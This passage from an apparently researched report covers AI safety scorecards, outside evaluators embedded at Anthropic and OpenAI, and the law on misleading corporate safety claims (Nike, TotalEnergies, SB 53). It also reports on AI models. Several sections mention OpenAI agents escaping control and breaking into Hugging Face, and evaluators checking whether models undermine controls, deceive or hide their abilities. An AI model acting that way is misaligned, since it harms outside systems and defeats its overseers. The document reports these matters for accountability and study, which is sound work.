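Outside groups also publish two regular scorecards on AI developers. Academics at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, such as where its data came from and how much computing it used. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, produces the AI Safety Index. The institute gives a panel of experts evidence on 35 indicators, and the experts grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

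The table compares their editions of December 2025 with the White House study.

| Company | White House study | Transparency Index | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 out of 100 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 out of 100 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 out of 100 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 out of 100 | D |
| IBM | 53% | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |

IBM's results are mediocre in one column and outstanding in the next. The Transparency Index gives a company the same credit for disclosing a bad practice as for disclosing a good one, and many of its questions concern data and suppliers, which the White House commitments hardly mention. The Safety Index rates a company's precautions, so it comes closer to measuring what most critics care about. But it relies more on the experts' judgement, and the institute that organises it also campaigns.

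The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers had replaced many of the questions with harder ones and changed the list of companies, so the fall doesn't by itself show that developers became more secretive. Neither index can show that a developer changed something because of criticism, but the individual answers behind the scores are useful for checking whether a developer kept a particular promise.

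### METR at Anthropic

Promises to admit outside evaluators are harder to judge, because the companies have partly kept them and the terms differ a good deal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance,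 such as customers' data or the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published its first large report from inside the company three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

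The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. For this report, it could redact anything that was not already public, which is much more than the categories it announced in October would cover. This may be because the work started on 12 August, before Anthropic announced those terms. The next report will be a better test of them.

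METR is allowed to announce its conclusions but not the details behind them, which still tells the public more than it knew before. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with this figure, but few readers would have guessed that the company was so close to two, and only somebody with access to the private report could have told them.

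In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

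METR contradicted Anthropic on two important points in its November reports, which is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, but the objection about authority remains. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In his promise of 12 September, Sam Altman also mentioned access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, but it did not. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within the access it has.

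Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how good OpenAI's own tests are. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

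| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Much the same tools as the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
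| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it affected the conclusions |

Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation, NPR reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms would probably deter an employee who wanted to pass on a warning quietly.

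Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack arose so early in development that tests of finished models could not have caught it. If Transluce found something similar in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings, but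 it could not tell the public.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers often give software companies this time so that criminals don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. A delay could also keep a bad finding out of the news while a company launches a model.

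Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, as Mowshowitz notes, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it does less to inform outsiders.

The November terms fall short of what Altman promised, but they seem better than OpenAI's earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said that OpenAI had not made it change any conclusions, but would have had the legal right to block those that rested on non-public information. It also said that nobody should mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publish unfavourable findings and explain what was missing from them.

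### The six questions applied to both

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the accusation? | Yes, if the charge is that developers mark their own work | Yes, and it concentrates on models in training and internal use, where the summer's trouble began |
| Does it name a dated and measurable act? | Yes: six people, already at work | Yes: four organisations, though with shorter and narrower tasks |
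| Does it cost the company something? | Little money, but a risk of embarrassment and leaks | The same, with more control over the risk |
| Does it bind the company? | It can't veto a report, but it can end the access | It decides on each request for more access; Transluce can appeal to the board's safety committee |
| Does it allow outside checking? | Yes, though readers of the first report had to take much of it on trust | In part, because of the limits on employees' statements and unreleased models |
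| Would it have happened anyway? | Some of it, since METR was there before the pledge | Some of it, since OpenAI already used outside testers |

Anthropic does better on checking and somewhat better on binding itself, though neither company promised to follow an evaluator's recommendations. METR can report that a threshold has probably been crossed, but Anthropic decides what to do next.

Whether the agreements count as substantive depends on what the critics wanted. Some objected that nobody outside a developer could verify its statements about safety, and the conduct they criticised did change, a lot at Anthropic and less at OpenAI. The hunger strikers wanted the AI race itself to stop, so for them an evaluator working inside the company is a symbolic reply, however good the evaluator's access.

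### How much of this did activists cause?

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, and PauseAI did not protest about it until 30 June, so the protest cannot have caused the publication. The protest may have encouraged Google to publish later model cards on time, but so may the complaints journalists and researchers had made in the spring. The three leading developers wrote their first safety frameworks before they promised any government to have one, so those promises cannot be why they wrote them.

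AI developers were also giving outside evaluators more access before the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) called independent assessments critical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR also records that one of its staff spent three weeks that spring attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's team was inside Anthropic a month before Amodei's pledge.

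The hack and the resignation at Anthropic probably sped up the changes. Anthropic itself mentions its September pledge and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI also had a motive to match a rival. All these pressures came within about ten weeks and affected both companies, so nobody can compare a developer that faced them with a similar one that didn't.

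OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements is the clearest case of criticism changing conduct. The company had used the clause for years and dropped it within about a week of the Vox report. Former employees and a journalist prompted the change, though, and no campaign group seems to have demanded it beforehand.

Activists may have had a slower influence that dates can't reveal, by getting reporters and officials to care about AI safety. This influence will become harder to detect because, since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that publishes a framework now may be doing so more to comply with the law than to respond to critics.

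## When is a misleading claim of responsibility unlawful?

Most symbolic replies break no law. A company under attack may boast about its scholarships, say that it cares and express hope for the future, even if this distracts people from the accusation. It risks breaking the law when it makes a specific false claim about its own conduct to customers or investors.

### What a claimant has to show

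The rules differ between countries, but a claimant normally has to point to a statement of fact. Vague self-praise that no sensible person would rely on, which American lawyers call puffery, does not count, and an honest hope often doesn't either.

The statement must also mislead, though it need not be false. In the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), the test is whether "members of the public are likely to be deceived", and an accurate statement can still be deceptive under that test. A statement can also mislead by leaving out something important. Finally, the statement must be one that could affect what its audience buys or where they invest. Some claimants must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money.

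The clothing company accused of letting a supplier lock in its night shift could express the same thought in three ways.

| What the company says | What a claimant could check | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We care about the safety of the people who make our clothes." | Nothing definite | Low in most places |
| "We aim to give the people who make our clothes safe exits by 2028." | Whether it had a plan when it said so, and what it left out | Depends on the court |
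| "The people who make our clothes all have exits that open from the inside." | Every door | High if some are locked |

A claimant who says the second sentence was misleading would do better to show that the company had no plan when it announced the aim, because missing the 2028 target wouldn't prove it. The third sentence carries the most risk and is the most useful to the activists, because they can check it.

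### Who can act

| Who acts | What they usually have to show besides a misleading statement that matters |
|---|---|
| Consumer regulator | Nothing more; no customer needs to have lost money |
| Customer | Often, that they bought the product because of the statement |
| Competitor | Harm to its own business |
| Campaign group | That the law allows it to sue for the public or for the cause it defends |
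| Investor (US securities fraud) | That the company knew or was reckless, that investors relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss |
| Securities regulator | Some degree of fault, depending on the rule, but no reliance or loss |

Competitors have the money and industry knowledge to sue over misleading claims, though they may have no interest in the public good. According to the law firm Proskauer, Multiple Energy Technologies sued Hologenix, a rival manufacturer, for false advertising. Hologenix agreed to pay $2.5 million and to restrict its claims that American regulators had approved its product.

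Investors have a harder task. A union pension fund sued the computer maker Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010, when an internal investigation had concluded that he broke the company's code of ethics. The fund argued that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by publishing and praising the code while Hurd was breaking it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against the fund, reasoning that a code of ethics sets out how a company wants its people to behave and does not assert that they all do.

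### Kasky v. Nike

The best-known American case on this subject concerned Nike's replies to its critics. In October 1996 the television programme *48 Hours* reported on conditions in the factories that made Nike's shoes. Over the next year newspapers carried accusations that workers there earned less than the local minimum wage, worked illegal amounts of overtime, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection. Some critics called for boycotts.

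Nike replied that the factories obeyed local laws on pay and safety, and that workers were protected from abuse and received free meals, free health care and, on average, double the local minimum wage. It made these statements in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletics directors. It also commissioned a report from the firm GoodWorks, based on an investigation by Andrew Young, a former US ambassador. Young found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions, and Nike bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise the report.

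An accurate average can still mislead. If the minimum wage is $1 an hour and an employer pays nine workers $2.15 an hour and a tenth 65 cents, their average wage is $2, double the minimum, but the tenth worker's pay is illegal.

Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued Nike in April 1998. At the time, California allowed anyone to sue over unfair business practices on behalf of the public, so he did not have to show that he had believed Nike or bought its shoes. He asked the court to make Nike give up the money it had earned through the statements and run a court-approved campaign to correct them.

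Nike replied that the US Constitution protected its statements as part of a public debate. Under American law, a speaker is generally liable for a false political statement only if they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Commercial speech has less protection, and a state may ban it if it is misleading. Two lower courts sided with Nike, but in May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three.

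The majority considered who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, universities bought them for their teams, and Nike meant its letters to newspapers to reach shoppers as well. One letter asked people to remember during the shopping season that Nike was "the industry's leader in improving factory conditions". The disputed statements were factual claims about Nike's own operations. The majority concluded that they were commercial speech, even though Nike was answering critics. A federal appeals court had taken the same view in 1977, when egg producers responded to health warnings by denying that any scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease.

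The ruling left Nike free to argue about globalisation, or about how responsible an American company should be for working conditions abroad. Those opinions kept full constitutional protection even in a press release that also made claims about wages.

Justice Chin objected in dissent that this handicapped one side of a debate. Nike's critics could make an honest mistake about its factories with little legal risk, but Nike could be sued for the same mistake. The majority answered that a company can check facts about its own business more easily than outsiders can, and that it will keep speaking because it wants sales. The first argument works better for wages, which appear in a supplier's accounts, than for sexual abuse, which a factory manager would try to hide from Nike as well as from outsiders.

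Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which accepted the case in January 2003, heard it in April and dismissed it on 26 June. The one-sentence order meant that the court should not have taken the case. Greenhouse (2003), in *Nike Free Speech Case Is Unexpectedly Returned to California*, reports that the vote was apparently six to three. Justice Stevens thought it was too early to decide the case because there had been no trial. Justice Breyer thought that Nike would probably win, and he disliked a law that let a "purely ideological plaintiff" take a political battle to court. The dismissal left the California ruling in place but did not endorse it.

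The two sides settled that September. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million over three years to the Fair Labor Association, which inspects factories, for monitoring and workers' education. Nike's annual revenue was $10.7 billion, so it took in $1.5 million about every 75 minutes. In the joint announcement, Nike (2003) pointed out that it had admitted no liability and that no court had ruled on whether its statements were true.

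Kasky's lawyer said that "Nike did make a lot of changes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*, and he was delighted to keep the California ruling. Other campaigners were angry about where the money went. Mokhiber, in *Nike Gets a Pass*, quotes a student activist who complained that Nike and its "corporate buddies" basically ran the association. (Universities and human rights groups belonged to it too.)

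Kasky could not bring the same case today. In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 64, which allows a private person to sue only if he or she "has lost money or property" through the unfair practice, as the California Supreme Court's *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's, LLC* (2006) explains. Public prosecutors kept their powers. The court later eased the limit on private suits in a case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. It held that people lose money if they buy a product because of a deceptive label and would not have bought it otherwise. A runner who bought Nike shoes because of the company's statements about wages might therefore be able to sue, but a citizen who merely disbelieved the statements could not.

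### TotalEnergies in Paris

French law lets approved environmental associations bring the kind of suit that California no longer allows people like Kasky to bring. In March 2022 Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the oil company TotalEnergies and its French electricity and gas subsidiary over a publicity campaign. The company had changed its name from Total the year before and announced an "ambition" to become carbon neutral by 2050, "together with society".

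The Paris Judicial Court (2025) held on 23 October 2025 that consumers would understand "ambition" and "commitment" in the same way, rejecting TotalEnergies' argument that an ambition is a wish and not a commitment. It also found that the company had used "carbon neutrality" in the sense of the Paris Agreement, the international climate treaty of 2015. Scientific studies in line with that agreement called for an end to investment in new oil and gas fields, but TotalEnergies relied on its own scenario, in which such investment continued. The judges declined to say whether this scenario was realistic. They faulted the company for not telling customers about it, because customers might believe that buying its electricity helped bring about a low-carbon economy as scientists recommended.

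The weakest part of the judgment is its finding that the claims affected what people bought. TotalEnergies had commissioned a survey in which price was the deciding factor for French consumers. The court replied that environmental qualities increasingly matter as well, but cited no evidence about these customers.

Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) calls the ruling a landmark, the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy. The law firm Jones Day titled its summary *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). Both descriptions are fair. Of the 44 communications the associations had complained about, the court classified 24 as not containing the disputed phrases, 17 as containing them but not directly connected with selling anything, and 3 as misleading. All three came from the subsidiary's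 commercial website, one from a page listing five good reasons to choose the company.

The associations lost all their claims about natural gas and biofuels. They had challenged the company's statements that gas emits the least of any fossil fuel and that biofuels cut emissions by at least half. The court did not decide whether these statements were true, because the company had made them in posts about its strategy, not to sell fuel to consumers.

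One of the 17 was a direct reply to activists. In February 2023 TotalEnergies used Facebook and Instagram to rebut the charge that its new oil projects in East Africa were irresponsible, and its first argument was its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. The court treated the post as information that fell outside consumer law, although it found the use of the same ambition unlawful on a page that sold electricity.

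The California judges might have decided differently about that post, since it concerned the company's own operations and many readers presumably bought fuel. But Kasky had a letter in which Nike appealed to shoppers, and nothing in the Paris judgment suggests that the associations had similar evidence. A company that wants to stay out of court under either approach can avoid referring to its products when it replies to activists.

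TotalEnergies had to pay only €39,000, made up of €8,000 to each association and €15,000 towards their legal costs. It also had to remove the one message still online or pay €10,000 a day for up to 180 days. The home page of its French website had to link to the decision. According to Columbia Law School, the company said it would not appeal. The publicity probably hurt it more than the payment, as publicity usually does in a boycott.

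### The rules in December 2026

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition | Applies since 27 September 2026 |
| European Union | Green Claims Directive, which would make companies have claims verified before publishing them | Proposed in 2023, stalled since June 2025 |
| United Kingdom | The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court | In force since April 2025 |
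| Canada | Companies must be able to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business | In force since June 2024; the government proposed in November 2025 to loosen the rules |
| United States, federal | The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and competitors can sue over false advertising | Long established |
| California | The law that Kasky used, as amended in 2004 | In force |

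The EU directive changes the most, adding several practices to a list of those that are always banned. One is a generic claim such as "green" or "eco-friendly" from a company that can't show recognised excellent environmental performance. Another is a claim that a product has no effect on the climate because the company has paid to cut emissions elsewhere.

A company that advertises an ambition for its future environmental performance, as TotalEnergies did, must now also support it with public commitments in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must have measurable targets, deadlines and resources, and an independent expert must check the company's progress regularly. Almost a year before this provision applied, the Paris court quoted it and interpreted the older French law in light of it. The directive also covers misleading claims about a product's social characteristics, so the clothing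 company could face a complaint about its doors. The strict rule on future plans, however, concerns only the environment.

A directive binds governments directly but companies only through national law. The delays in several countries therefore matter, even though judges there can interpret existing law as the Paris court did.

Companies, by contrast, complain that they have no clear way to prove environmental claims are true, even though they may no longer make unfounded ones (Gros, 2026, *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*). The Green Claims Directive was meant to provide a way to prove them. Small firms in particular had worried about the cost of having every claim verified.

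In 2024, Canada amended its law to require companies to substantiate claims about their business by an internationally recognised method and, from June 2025, to let campaign groups ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed to drop both provisions, saying that the rules had led some companies to slow or reverse their efforts to protect the environment.

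In the United States, federal enforcement depends heavily on which claims the Federal Trade Commission chooses to pursue. Its Green Guides explain which environmental claims it considers deceptive, but they are not binding, and the current version dates from 2012. States can act when the commission doesn't, and since 2024 California has required companies that claim to be carbon neutral to publish how they reached that conclusion.

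### Truer claims, or fewer?

A company that faces liability can check a claim before making it, or it can say nothing. Suppose the clothing company would earn an extra $600,000 by advertising that all its factories have safe exits, but there is a 10 percent chance that one of them doesn't. If the claim is false, the company will have to pay $10 million. If it advertises without checking, it can expect to lose $400,000 (0.1 × $10 million − $600,000). If inspectors charge $200,000 to find out for certain, it can expect to make $340,000 (0.9 × $600,000 − $200,000), so it will pay for the inspection and advertise only if the claim is true.

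A smaller company that would earn only $100,000 from the same claim would expect to lose $110,000 by checking it. It will stay silent, even though the claim is probably true. Liability therefore improves the claims of companies for which checking is cheap compared with the benefit, and silences some of the others. (This is one cause of greenhushing.)

Where puffery is lawful, a cautious legal department can also replace a specific claim, such as "every exit opens from the inside", with a vague one, such as "we care about safety", which activists can't check. The EU's ban on generic claims partly prevents this in environmental advertising. It may lead companies to be more specific, or to drop the subject.

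More than half of the environmental claims on products in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, so many of the claims that disappear will be no loss.

When Canada's new rules passed in June 2024, the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website. It blamed uncertainty about what the law required. Its critics inferred that it couldn't support its claims.

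When Nike settled with Kasky, it also announced that it would not publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its public appearances in California. Nike had an interest in making the ruling look harmful, but withholding the report did deprive activists of information. In 2005 it resumed reporting and included a list of the factories that made its products, which activists had wanted for years. Proposition 64 had passed a few months earlier, so Nike may have felt safer from lawsuits. It may also have decided that staying silent would hurt it more than publishing the list.

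## Can an AI developer be held liable for what it says about safety?

AI developers are subject to the same consumer and investor protection laws as other companies. Since January 2026, a California law has also covered what they say about severe dangers. No court seems to have ruled yet that a developer of general-purpose AI misled people about safety, but several pending cases raise the question.

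### AI washing

Regulators began with companies that exaggerated their use of AI or what it could do, a practice called AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the SEC (2024), both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. Delphia had claimed that it trained AI on collective data to make investment predictions. Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing* reports that Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and that neither admitted or denied the charges.

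In April 2025, federal prosecutors brought criminal fraud charges against Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app called Nate. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors said workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

The Federal Trade Commission has acted for consumers. It made DoNotPay pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. It also brought a case against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools. One scanner had missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing.

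These cases were about whether the AI existed or worked. The Evolv case comes closest to being about safety, but only because the scanner was meant to detect weapons; nobody claimed that the scanner itself was dangerous.

Proving that a developer lied about safety is harder than proving that it lied about whether software or a person completes a purchase, because "safe" is a matter of degree and partly a prediction. A claimant will usually do better to challenge what the developer said about its precautions, such as tests or monitoring, because records can show whether it took them.

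### What Cruise told investors

A case about self-driving cars shows how much the wording matters. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed.

Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, explain that the judge treated two descriptions of the cars differently. Investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could compare the cars with the definition. The judge also compared Cruise's public account of the accident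 with what it had to tell regulators. (In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.)

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "every" and to prefer plain language that nobody can measure against a technical definition.

Investor suits about AI are still rare. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 class actions in 2025, which implies 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023.

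### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two bans on false statements:

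- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim could therefore still break the law.

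A large developer must also comply with its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could have a defence for saying it complied, but not necessarily for failing to comply.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the law, even if it misled many people. So would a claim about a capable model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold.

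Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That section mentions only large developers. Smaller developers are forbidden to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no fine for them.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the changes included adding the good-faith exception, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million, and narrowing the definition of some safety incidents to require actual harm. The last change mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. In August, OpenAI asked California to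 strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The bans on false statements apply even when an incident does not meet the reporting threshold. A developer may have no duty to report an escape but still break the law by misleading the public about how well it controls its models.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois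 has since passed a similar law.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold for the strictest rules | 10^26 operations, plus revenue | 10^26 operations, plus revenue | 10^25 operations |
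| Misleading statements | Banned, including those to the public | Banned, including those to the public | Fines for misleading the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

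A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Three percent of its annual revenue is $300 million.

The EU rules allow much larger fines, but they mainly govern what a developer tells the European Commission. If a developer described its tests accurately to the Commission but exaggerated them in a blog post, a critic would have to use ordinary consumer law, as the French associations did against TotalEnergies.

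### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The first public test of the California law came in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, the small watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

OpenAI had for the first time treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework called for extra protection against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said this protection was necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had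 clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

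The dispute is about both the framework's wording and the evidence. If OpenAI's reading is right, it needed the safeguards only if the model had the ability, and its test results would at least help it argue that it claimed compliance in good faith. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the results hardly matter, because the "High" rating alone required the safeguards. Either way, OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by clarifying the framework before the release.

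The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, though the two sides may disagree about what it promised. No court seems to have ruled on either allegation.

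### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page, and not SB 53. (The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into such a case.)

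The older law has advantages for a prosecutor. It does not require that anyone face a catastrophe, and it makes no exception for good faith. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count one misleading statement as many violations if it reached many people. The penalties for 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has acknowledged missing warnings. The case may therefore depend on exactly what the company had promised and whether the promise mattered to the people who read it.

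Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its claim that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe "by default", and the impression that it tests its products adequately. The complaint alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week instead of the months needed, so that it could launch the model a day before a Google product. It also repeats a press report that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team 1 or 2 percent of the company's computing power after promising 20 percent.

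The claim about the mission is probably the weakest because it is so general. The computing promise was specific, but Florida would have to connect it to the consumers it says OpenAI deceived. Few of them probably chose a chatbot because of a research team's budget. The statement about teenagers is fairly specific and directed at parents.

In November 2026 four activist nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Under Proposition 64, the groups must show that they lost money or property. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help them, because it lets an organisation treat as a loss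 the resources it spent responding to a threat to its mission.

Most suits by private individuals concern what the product did. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits on behalf of people harmed by ChatGPT, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Such suits can succeed even if the company never said anything misleading about safety.

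OpenAI could argue, as Nike did, that its safety statements are part of a public debate. Under the California ruling against Nike, that defence would be stronger for a prediction about AI's effect on humanity than for a factual claim about OpenAI's own tests.

### Two safety claims compared

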